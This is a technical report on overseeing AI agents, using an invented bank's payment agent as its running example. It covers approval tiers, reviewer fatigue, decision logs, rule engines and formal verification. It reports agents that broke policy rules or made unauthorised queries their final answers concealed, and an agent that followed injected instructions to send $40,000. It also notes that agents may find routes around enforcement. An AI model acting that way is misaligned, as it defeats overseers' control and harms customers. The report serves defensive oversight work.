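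A better display may save time without preventing mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. The right display may also depend on the type of error. *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA experiment with consumers, found that the effect of an explanation on people's ability to judge a credit decision varied with the type of error. A bank should therefore test its approval screen on the mistakes it most wants people to catch.

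### How many requests people can review

Suppose the bank's agents propose 1,000 actions a day, the engine escalates 8% of them, and each review takes four minutes:

```
1,000 × 0.08 × 4 minutes = 320 minutes = 5.3 hours
```

That is most of one person's working day. Moving the tier boundary can change it a great deal:

| Tier boundary | Requests a day | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 5.3 hours |
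| A person also approves 250 routine retries of failed payments | 330 | 22 hours |
| The agent may release 50 small payments alone, subject to a running total | 30 | 2 hours |

The second boundary could result from a broad reading of the Bank of Thailand's rule on approving transfers. That boundary would require at least three full-time approvers. A single approver with 5.3 hours a day for the work would have 58 seconds for each request.

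Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how escalating too much could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, then gets steadily worse:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − capacity))
```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th review. By the end of the bank's 80 requests, this reviewer would catch only one dangerous request in five. In Turan's test on 125 mostly difficult coding actions, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so a bank can't use these figures to find its own limit.

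### How well people catch bad requests

Several experiments have measured this with real people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in which a clearly dangerous command replaced a single approval prompt during a coding session. Yan asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect.

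| Experiment | People | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Yan, with a prompt for every action | 34 members of the public | 59.6% of actions outside the task |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 39% of hidden defects (28 of 71 tasks) |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt among many routine ones, as a bank's approvers probably would, while 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were bad. Some of those seven were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the group approved. The 35% who let the assistant read private messages are harder to excuse.

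The supplied checks in the programming study did not catch the hidden defects, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found a similar habit among developers, who sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Expertise helped, with advanced programmers resolving 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

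Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many users turn the prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 damage reports partly to automatic approval.

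### Automation bias, and what might reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. If approvers have this bias, the approval tier may add a signature but little protection, and leave the approver to take the blame. Anthropic's 13.6% figure makes this objection hard to dismiss.

Sending people fewer requests, the usual remedy for approval fatigue, may not be enough to make their review reliable. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that fatigue matters. But even 17% is far below the perfect fresh reviewer in Turan's simulation. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw only 10 prompts because an automated check had cleared the other eight actions. They approved 46% of the out-of-task actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw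 all 18.

A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They still approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that their own rules escalated to them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent attempted the action. For private data, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every out-of-task action without affecting the task. A bank should automatically deny any action it already knows it would refuse, rather than escalate it.

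Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the agent's work. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time repairing it. Review time is most useful for finding approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the work. An approval made in two seconds is almost certainly careless, though one that takes four minutes can be careless too.

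The bank can measure the catch rate directly by seeding the queue with fake requests that approvers should refuse, such as a payment whose confirmation note names the wrong company, and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment did this safely by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. If the bank's approvers caught 40 of 50 seeded requests, the true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%.

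Seeded cases might also keep approvers alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants who had just dealt with a visible failure caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When a correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. Showing people their results may work better. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice could explain some of the increase.

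An automated reviewer could also check requests before they reach a person. In Anthropic's test, its reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, and the testers weren't working on their own code. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may add most when they can spot inconsistencies. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a lending experiment in which human review improved decisions when evaluators overrode the algorithm mainly where they noticed it had contradicted itself. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too much. This supports showing the approver of the £40,000 payment the confirmed account and the mismatched name side by side.

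### GAIE's evidence and its speed estimate

Kang lists the evidence a bank should keep for each tier of AI-written code:

| Evidence | Strictest | Middle | Lightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the task got its tier | Required | Required | Required |
| Trace of the agent's work | Required | Required | Required |
| Security scans and test results | Required | Required | Required |
| Reviewer's identity | Required | Required | No |
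| Authorisation to deploy | Signed | Signed | Automatic |
| Monitoring and anomaly detection | Required | Required | Required |

The strictest and middle tiers have identical requirements in this table. Elsewhere, for the strictest tier only, Kang adds review times, the reason for the decision and any changes the reviewer made. A bank following the lists exactly wouldn't have the review times it needs to detect rushed approvals in the middle tier.

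Kang estimates that tiered oversight preserves 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised coding agents, with a central estimate of 91%. This comes from a model, not from measurements. The central figure weights the assumed speed in each tier by that tier's share of tasks, which Kang puts at 70% for the lightest, 20% for the middle and 10% for the strictest:

```
0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%
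```

Even on these assumptions, 91% is probably too high, because slow tasks take up more of the time than fast ones. An agent that does half its tasks at full speed and the rest at half speed needs 1.5 times as long, so its average speed is 67%, not 75%. If tasks are otherwise equally long and the agent does them one after another, Kang's assumptions give 88%, with a range of 78–96%.

### Decision logs and rule versions

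To let an examiner repeat the decision on the £40,000 payment, the log entry might look like this:

```
{"call": "release_payment HP-2291, GBP 40000",
 "facts": "snapshot 8841, 09:52",
 "rules": "payments v41",
 "confirmed_payees": "v310", "approvers": "v12",
 "first_outcome": "escalate",
 "approver": "ops-22",
 "opened": "09:55", "decided": "09:59",
 "reason": "Name change confirmed with customer",
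 "second_outcome": "allow",
 "result": "released 09:59"}
```

If the bank later lowers the agent's limit from £50,000 to £30,000, an examiner who tests the payment against the current rules will get "deny" and might conclude that the agent broke them. An examiner who tests it against version 41 will get "allow". The lists need version numbers too, because removing the payee from the confirmed list would also change the result. Hsu and colleagues would record the model version, tools, credentials and policy settings, and when that configuration was in force.

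The log must also record whether the action succeeded. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested file edits (1.1%) never took effect, so a log of requests alone would have listed changes that didn't exist.

Complete logs can expose secrets. In the same coding sessions, 1,326 records contained text that looked like passwords or access tokens. Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that removes such text before storing anything and also leaves out prompts, messages and file contents. This protects privacy, but the bank couldn't reproduce a payment decision from a log this sparse. It could keep the facts behind each decision in a separate store with tighter access and put only a reference to them in the log, as in the example.

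Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, a commentary on the FCA's review, advises boards to ask how the firm knows that an AI system works as intended. The entry above shows that ops-22 had the request open for four minutes before approving it. The bank would also need the results of its seeded tests to show a supervisor that such approvals catch mistakes.

### Moving actions between tiers

GAIE allows less oversight after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments with no anomalies. Reviewers must also have rejected fewer than 5% of proposals, and the compliance team must agree.

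Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence. If each one fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^20 = 0.05    →  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%
(1 − 0.01)^n = 0.05  →  n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1
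```

An agent with 20 clean deployments could therefore still fail about 14% of the time. To bound the failure rate at 1%, the bank needs 299 deployments with no failures, or 473 with one. An agent with a 13.9% failure rate would also reach 20 clean deployments in a row by luck after about 137 deployments on average, unless somebody stopped it or fixed the problem first.

Clean deployments under supervision also reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewer. If reviewers rejected 4% of proposals because they were harmful, the agent would still pass Kang's test, but those proposals would go ahead without reviewers. A reviewer who never rejects anything makes the agent look even better. The bank should instead count how many of the agent's original proposals were safe to carry out as written, and use seeded tests to check that its reviewers can tell which proposals are safe.

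At 20 proposals a day, the bank could collect 299 in 15 days. For an action that comes up once a month, it would take 25 years. For such a rare action, the bank would have to test the agent in a copy of the system or leave the action in the approval tier.

Khan and Kumar K S propose different gates for coding agents, based on measures of the evidence behind their work:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
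|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded |
| L2 | Finish a task without approval at each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a flag that there was none |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | Checks behind at least 95% of completion claims, and a record of every file version |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within set rules | Signed records, tests of the finished work, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

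These gates would catch an agent that had 20 clean deployments but rarely checked its own work. In the 45 sessions, 42% of completion claims were backed by a check, compared with a target of 95%. The target also needs a minimum sample size, because 19 backed claims out of 20 would meet it but are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. The prototype also counts failed checks as evidence, and the component that would enforce the levels doesn't exist yet.

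Both schemes make it easier for an agent to lose autonomy than to gain it. Kang's scheme restores stricter oversight immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation or scope, or a new link to a strategic function. Khan and Kumar K S would demote an agent automatically when a measure passes its threshold, for example after a model upgrade makes the agent leave more work unchecked.

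Automatic demotion can overload the approvers just when they need to be careful. If a fault moved the invented bank's 250 daily payment retries into the approval tier, approvers would have nearly 17 more hours of review a day. Stopping the retries until engineers had found the fault would be safer, unless the bank had spare approvers.

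## What enforcement achieves in tests

Most tests of enforcement run the same agent on simulated tasks with and without rules. These tests are useful mainly for measuring how often agents break the rules when nothing stops them, how much of a written policy the rules can cover, and whether agents can still finish their work when the rules are enforced. Counting forbidden actions in the runs with rules proves little, because a working policy engine stops everything its rules forbid.

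### How much of a policy exact rules can cover

Few safety tests for agents contain enforceable rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Hong, She and colleagues (2026), reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% stated no requirement specific enough to check. Most of these gave the agent no safety instructions. In one, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Others set only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

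Hong and colleagues then examined detailed policies for three simulated agents: an airline's customer-service agent from τ²-bench, an in-car voice assistant, and the medical-records assistant from MedAgentBench. They set aside sentences that only gave information or covered things the agent couldn't affect, and judged whether exact rules could enforce the rest.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by exact rules |
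|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| **Total** | **126** | **93 (74%)** |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five, all medical, needed software that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information. The requirements that exact rules couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, and judgements such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

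Of the three policies, the medical one is closest to a regulated operator's but also the least realistic, because language models wrote it. Mondl and colleagues translated the same 88-rule policy into Cedar. Even enforceable rules can be hard to write. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the 34 in the medical policy because those rules needed an expert to supply details such as the right dosage units for each medicine.

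### Violations and task success

With the policy only in their instructions, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20–78% of tasks, depending on the test. The 78% comes from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate an agent that could send general web requests. These are the results for ordinary tasks, with a separate tool for each operation:

| Test and model | Tasks with a violation, without enforcement | Task success without enforcement | Task success with enforcement |
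|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The violation rates may be slightly overstated, because Hong and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the information a check needed. Task success rose in all four tests, but only the increases in the car and medical tests were statistically significant. The airline test had just 50 tasks, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

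Hong and colleagues suggest that enforcement can help because a refusal explains which rule the agent broke. The agent can then try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. This fits the runs they inspected, but they didn't test whether the explanation or the block itself caused the improvement.

NOMOS, the compiler that turns written policies into checked rules, reduced violations more with a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B. Yu and colleagues counted violations using separate handwritten rules, so NOMOS was not evaluated against its own rules.

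| Policy | Violations among state-changing calls, without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, which refused 226 attempts. An agent that did nothing would also have no violations, so the lower rate is an improvement only if the agent still did its job. Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that difference could be due to chance. The gain in consistency was clearer, as the estimated chance of succeeding four times in a row on the same task rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. The change in retail success, from 52.4% to 50.2%, was not significant.

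The violation rates without NOMOS depend heavily on how one rule is read. The airline and retail policies both require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it. In the main figures, each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent listed together, the rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. With NOMOS they are 2.6% and 5.3%, a smaller reduction than in the main figures.

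A run can also complete its task while breaking a rule. Without NOMOS, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs did so, and the benchmark still gave them full credit. When only successful runs with no violations are counted, NOMOS raised retail success from 41.0% to 47.8%. Under the looser reading of the confirmation rule, the increase was only from 47.1% to 47.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

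### When one good rule does most of the work

A few handwritten rules can produce a similar improvement. For *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four small programs that checked an airline agent's proposed changes against the booking database. With GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). They repeated the experiment with 750 new runs per condition and found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

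Enforcement helped here because the airline's tools carried out any properly formatted request, even one the policy prohibited. Without the checks, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state with no error message. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. Because the check used the booking record rather than the customer's story, agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16.

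Nearly all the benefit came from that cancellation check. In an audit that included a fifth candidate, all 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were correct, while a check on baggage charges was right in only 2 of 42 cases. Removing the cancellation check from the set of five lowered task success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. These differences are small and may partly reflect chance, but they don't support the idea that adding more rules makes an agent work better.

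Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from enforcement in a retail test where the tools already rejected most forbidden changes. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, mainly because a faulty check blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Refusing an action also doesn't guarantee that the agent finds a better one. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

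The size of the overall gain depends on how often the rules apply:

```
overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a rule blocks something
               × gain on those tasks
```

In the airline test, a check blocked something in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points. If a bank's rules applied to only one task in 100, the same improvement would add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall success rate. That could still be worthwhile if the one task were a £40,000 payment.

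### Selected tasks and whole benchmarks

This also explains why the most impressive result for FORGE, the system that traces what influenced an action, is a poor guide to its average effect. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, chose six customer-service tasks to represent different kinds of violation and ran each task five times on each of three models. FORGE raised successes from 52 of 90 to 88 of 90, and the two remaining failures were reasoning errors by the model, not violations.

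The gains were much smaller when Palumbo and colleagues ran all 164 airline and retail tasks. Across 1,968 runs in each condition, airline success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% and retail success from 86.3% to 87.4%. Reddy and colleagues likewise measured a gain of 30 points on eight tasks chosen because violations were common, but only 12.4 points on all 50. Results for whole benchmarks are the better basis for estimating the effect on a bank's daily work.

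Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a group of agents that research drug side effects. The agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs, with at least one in every run. FORGE stopped all of these. The agents reached the right conclusion in every run, with or without FORGE, so their final answers wouldn't have revealed the violations.

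### The bill that NOMOS refused to pay

The test most similar to the invented bank is AgentDojo's banking suite, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The suite has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and compiled it into three rules. The most important rule allows payments only to recipients named by the user or already in the account's transaction history.

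They compared NOMOS with several alternatives, including Progent, in which a language model writes a new policy for each request:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

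In one ordinary task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The recipient's account number appears only in that file, so the user hasn't named it and the user's account has never paid it. NOMOS therefore refuses the payment. The same refusal protects the user when an attacker puts another account number in the bill, because the rule cannot distinguish a genuine new payee from a fraudulent one.

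The fall from 79.2% to 70.8% is only four runs out of 48, and NOMOS didn't cause all of it. Of the three calls it refused, two were attempts to pay this bill and the third was a refund that the agent was mistakenly sending to the user's own account. The other losses came from runs in which NOMOS refused nothing. With only 16 different tasks, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 21 points to a small gain. Yu and colleagues revised the policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks, so the 70.8% may be somewhat high.

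In a real bank, the agent could show the customer the new account number and ask whether to pay it. In AgentDojo, the agent gets one instruction and can't ask anyone, so the rule probably hinders it more in the test than it would in practice.

The 0% figure also leaves out runs in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions but sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. This happened in 8 of 288 attack runs, and in 11 of 140 runs with another model, Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but the agent sent $40,000 to a known payee in four payments of $10,000. AgentDojo didn't count this as a successful attack because the money didn't reach the attacker. A cap on the running total for each payee could have stopped the later payments.

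Whether the protection is worth the refusals depends on how common attacks are and what each mistake costs. Suppose a failed ordinary task takes £20 of staff time, a successful attack costs £5,000, and the measured rates apply. If *a* is the share of tasks that contain an attack, NOMOS saves money when:

```
a × 46.5% × £5,000 > (1 − a) × 8.3% × £20
a > 0.07%, or about one task in 1,400
```

Rules based on who named the recipient suit payments much better than open-ended office work, where they can block far more legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo's workplace-messaging suite, NOMOS cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but ordinary task success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. People routinely ask a messaging assistant to open a link or write to a channel that it finds in someone else's message, and the rule forbids this. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE also reduced ordinary task success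 on AgentDojo, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### How long a check takes

Exact rules take almost no time to evaluate. NOMOS needed about 3 millionths of a second per decision, and FORGE's median was under a thousandth of a second, including communication between the agent and the engine. A language model that reads the conversation before each change is much slower:

| Airline test | Average run | Extra model calls across 250 runs |
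|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 20.1 seconds | 0 |
| NOMOS | 21.3 seconds | 0 |
| Language-model checker | 37.1 seconds | 347 |

If the checks account for the whole difference between the last two rows, each check took about 11 seconds, which is far too long for a card payment. Task success was about the same as with NOMOS, but it fell when Yu and colleagues replaced the checker with a model that ran on their own computers. The agent's estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row was then 16%, compared with 32% under NOMOS. A bank that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider may have to accept a weaker checker.

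When rules are exact, most of the delay comes from the agent retrying after a refusal. In FORGE's 90-run customer-service test, runs took about 28% longer and model costs rose by about 25%. Clear refusal messages may therefore save more time than a faster policy engine.

### What the age of the models means

By late 2026, stronger models had replaced many of the tested ones. Hong and colleagues found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of airline tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%. Current models would probably break even fewer rules, so the violation rates in these studies don't reliably predict how a new agent will behave.

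Enforcement still helped somewhat newer models. In the test by Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 61.2% of airline runs without the checks and 71.6% with them. They didn't repeat the experiment, and the true gain could be close to zero. FORGE's smaller gains on the full benchmark were with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already did well without it.

As models improve, enforcement should add less to task success because there will be fewer mistakes to correct. The harm from a badly designed rule may not shrink, however. If a rule prohibits every new payee, even a perfect agent can't pay a legitimate bill from one without asking someone. The main reason for enforcement will then be to prevent rare, serious errors, which tests with a few hundred runs are too small to measure.

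More capable agents may also be better at getting around the rules. These benchmarks barely test that, because the agent can use only the tools it is given. An agent with a command line could look for another route, as the agent that attacked Google DeepMind's Tether did.

### From customer service to payments and power grids

The results apply best to agents that work with a small set of tools and clear records. A payment agent is fairly similar to an airline agent because both change database entries, and many of their rules depend on facts such as an amount, an owner or a date. The finding that simple checks can enforce most such rules therefore probably holds for many payment policies, although nobody in these studies tested it on a real payment policy.

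The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. Benchmark designers include many tasks that tempt an agent to break a rule, while most of a bank's failed payments may be routine. A bank's payment system may also already reject many forbidden transactions, as the retail tools did. Enforcing the same rule again would then add little benefit and create another place for mistakes.

Benchmarks also score most failures equally. An agent that leaves a valid payment on hold and one that sends £40,000 to a criminal each fail one task, although only the first mistake is easy to undo. Operators need to report these errors separately, with the amount of money or number of customers affected.

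Power grids are even less like the environments in these tests. The right command can depend on physical conditions that change within seconds, and refusing to act can cause damage. None of the benchmarks penalises an agent for leaving a line overloaded while it looks for a permitted alternative. Their results can support rules about who may change a control system's software, but provide almost no evidence about rules for operating circuit breakers.

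The approval tier is largely untested too. In the customer-service experiments, a language model played the customer and answered requests for confirmation. No human approver had to decide whether to release a payment after seeing hundreds of similar requests, so the results don't measure how well the rules work when tired staff handle the approvals.

All four studies tested enforcement in simulations, not in live use at a bank, utility, hospital or cloud operator. Simulations can show that a mechanism works but not how much harm it would prevent at a particular company.

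An operator could collect better evidence before it blocks any actions. Hong and colleagues measured violations by running their rules in a mode that recorded what the rules would have refused but let the agent continue. A bank could do the same with an agent whose actions staff already approve. A reviewer who hadn't seen the rule's decision would judge whether each action recorded as a refusal should have gone ahead. The reviewer should also check a sample of the actions the rules allowed, because the recorded refusals wouldn't include a harmful payment that no rule caught.

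## Checking that rules match business intent

For a bank's rules to be right, the code has to satisfy a stated property, such as "nobody approves a payment they requested", and that property has to express what the people responsible for the policy meant. Software can often prove that the code satisfies the property, but only people can confirm that the property is the one they wanted.

Palumbo and colleagues make the same division for FORGE, and call getting its rules right "a separate authoring obligation".

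The invented bank's manual requires approval from "a second member of staff". A proof can establish that the approver differs from the requester for every possible request, but not whether the manual's author would have accepted an approver who reports to the requester. Whether the law would accept one is a separate question.

### What a solver can establish

Most automated checks of a policy ask a solver to search for one kind of request:

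| Question | What the solver searches for | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Can this rule ever apply? | A request that meets all the rule's conditions | The rule never fires, perhaps because its conditions contradict each other |
| Can the agent ever perform this action? | A request for the action that the policy allows | The action is unreachable |
| Do a permission and a prohibition conflict? | A request that matches both | They never overlap |
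| Does the new version permit anything the old one refused? | A request that only the new version allows | The change didn't loosen the policy |

Even these general checks need some information about intent. If `release_payment` is unreachable, the policy has a fault, but `change_permissions` should be unreachable because it is in the human-only tier. Someone has to specify in the software which actions should be unreachable.

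Suppose the bank writes its payment rule in Cedar and gets one condition wrong. The author takes "a second member of staff" to mean someone other than whoever sent the request. The agent sends the request, so the rule compares the approver with the agent's login instead of with the employee who gave the agent its task:

```
allow when the payee is confirmed
  and currency = GBP
  and amount <= 50,000
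  and the approver is on the approvers' list
  and approver ≠ agent        (should be: approver ≠ requester)
```

A payment that ops-22 has approved goes through, and one that nobody has approved doesn't, so a quick test finds nothing wrong. The bank then asks the solver for a counterexample to the claim that nobody can approve their own request. To do this, it adds the opposite of the claim to the rule's conditions:

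```
all the conditions above
and approver = requester
```

The solver needs one set of values that satisfies every line. It can use the same login for the approver and the requester, provided that login is on the approvers' list and isn't the agent's. The login ops-14 fits, so the solver might return this:

```
payee = a confirmed account    currency = GBP    amount = 1
approver = ops-14    requester = ops-14    agent = agent-3
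```

Any amount up to £50,000 would work as well as £1. An engineer can send this request to the policy engine and see it pass. Once the author corrects the last condition, the solver has to satisfy both "approver ≠ requester" and "approver = requester". No values satisfy both, so the claim holds for every request. A similar search would have exposed the flaw in Kang's tiering algorithm, which can reduce a task's oversight when the task moves closer to customers.

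For Cedar policies, the solver finds a counterexample whenever one exists, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) adds that the search can always reach an answer. More expressive languages may not offer both guarantees. Palumbo and colleagues note that the corresponding checks on their Datalog rules can be incomplete when rules refer to themselves.

Comparing two versions of a policy predates AI agents. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) reviews earlier research on the effects of changing policies in XACML, an older access-control language. For a bank, the comparison is most useful when a change is meant to loosen the policy, because an accidental permission is easiest to overlook then.

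Suppose the bank wants its agent to release sterling payments under £10,000 to confirmed payees without approval, and the author forgets to repeat the payee condition. A plain comparison will report a difference even if the edit is correct. The bank should therefore exclude the change it intended:

```
the new version allows the request
and the old version does not
and not (currency = GBP and amount < 10,000
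         and the payee is confirmed)
```

The solver now returns a small payment to an unconfirmed account. With a correct edit, it would return nothing. Each search checks one request at a time, so it won't detect that five payments of £8,000 add up to £40,000 unless the request includes the running total.

A policy that denies everything would pass any check that something never happens. Vatsa and colleagues avoid this by checking each policy against a floor, which is a set of requests it must allow, and a ceiling, which is the most it may allow. In their album-sharing example, they deleted the rule against downloading tracks under embargo. The solver then returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, which the ceiling doesn't permit.

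Both limits come from the conditions the reviewer approved, so the finished policy can match the organisation's intent only as well as those conditions do.

### Proofs about generated code

Some policies are easier to write as ordinary programs than as Cedar rules. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function, together with a contract. The contract has preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The usual notation for a function *p* that meets its contract is:

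```
{preconditions} p {postconditions}
```

For the invented bank, a precondition might require the amount to be positive. A postcondition might require the approver and the requester to be different people whenever the function returns "allow".

VeriGuard works in four steps:

1. A model writes the function and the contract from a request in plain language.
2. It looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
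3. A model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model.

The mistaken payment rule would fail this proof if the contract compared the approver with the requester, but it would pass if the contract repeated the mistake and compared the approver with the agent. Miculicich and colleagues say that the user therefore has to confirm that the contract reflects their intent, but this check doesn't happen when no user is available in step 2.

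VeriGuard stopped every attack in the main tests. A language model that judged each action directly did too, but it interfered more with normal work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the model judge. It's unclear how much the proofs contribute to the protection, because the earlier steps had reduced successful attacks to zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the proof step. A model fills in the function's inputs while the agent is running, so if it misreads who approved a payment, even a proved function can give the wrong answer.

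*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of code that people have to check. For each rule, a model writes a formal Lean specification, a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. Lean verifies the proof, so people only need to compare the specification with the written policy.

On simulated telecoms tasks, an agent succeeded 83.77% of the time with these proved checkers, 87.70% with Python checkers that people had validated by hand, and 32.17% with no checkers. The proofs therefore replaced most of the manual code review, with a success rate only about four percentage points lower.

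A checker that enforces a policy as written can't correct mistakes in the policy itself. The telecoms policy let the agent add at most 2GB to a customer's data allowance, but the tasks required exactly 2GB, so a checker that accepted 1GB would have matched the text. Bhat and colleagues found this by reading a small number of recorded runs. Adding rules based on those runs raised success from 42.11% to 71.10%, before they added a further check on whether the agent had completed the task.

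Recorded runs can show that practice differs from the written policy, but not which is right. "Exactly 2GB" was correct here because the benchmark scored it that way. At a real telecoms company, the written limit might be correct and the staff's habit wrong.

With either system, people still have to choose the properties, define words such as "confirmed", and make sure the facts in each request are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues also recommend checking that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one rule in the code, and that every rule has a basis in the text.

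### Replaying past work

Past decisions provide evidence of intent that is independent of the policy's wording. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of an agent that had worked without the rules, and counted how many calls in the successful runs each rule would have refused. This is how they found the telecoms rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue.

The faulty rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, even though it had passed every structural check on the translation. The same condition applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would therefore have removed a sensible restriction along with the faulty one.

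NOMOS flags a rule for a particular tool when the rule refuses at least 90% of these calls. A high refusal rate doesn't always mean the rule is wrong. In successful airline runs, the confirmation rule refused 5 of 6 bookings, and the airline rules together refused 31 of 43 flight changes. Most refusals on the airline and retail tasks happened because the agent made a second change after a single "yes", which the policy arguably forbids. Someone has to read the refused calls to determine whether the rule or the agent's behavior is at fault.

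Replay is much worse at finding rules that are too loose. If the bank replayed its released payments through the rule that compares the approver with the agent, the rule would probably refuse none of them and appear correct. The bank should also replay payments that staff rejected. If a rule would have released one of them, it may be missing a condition.

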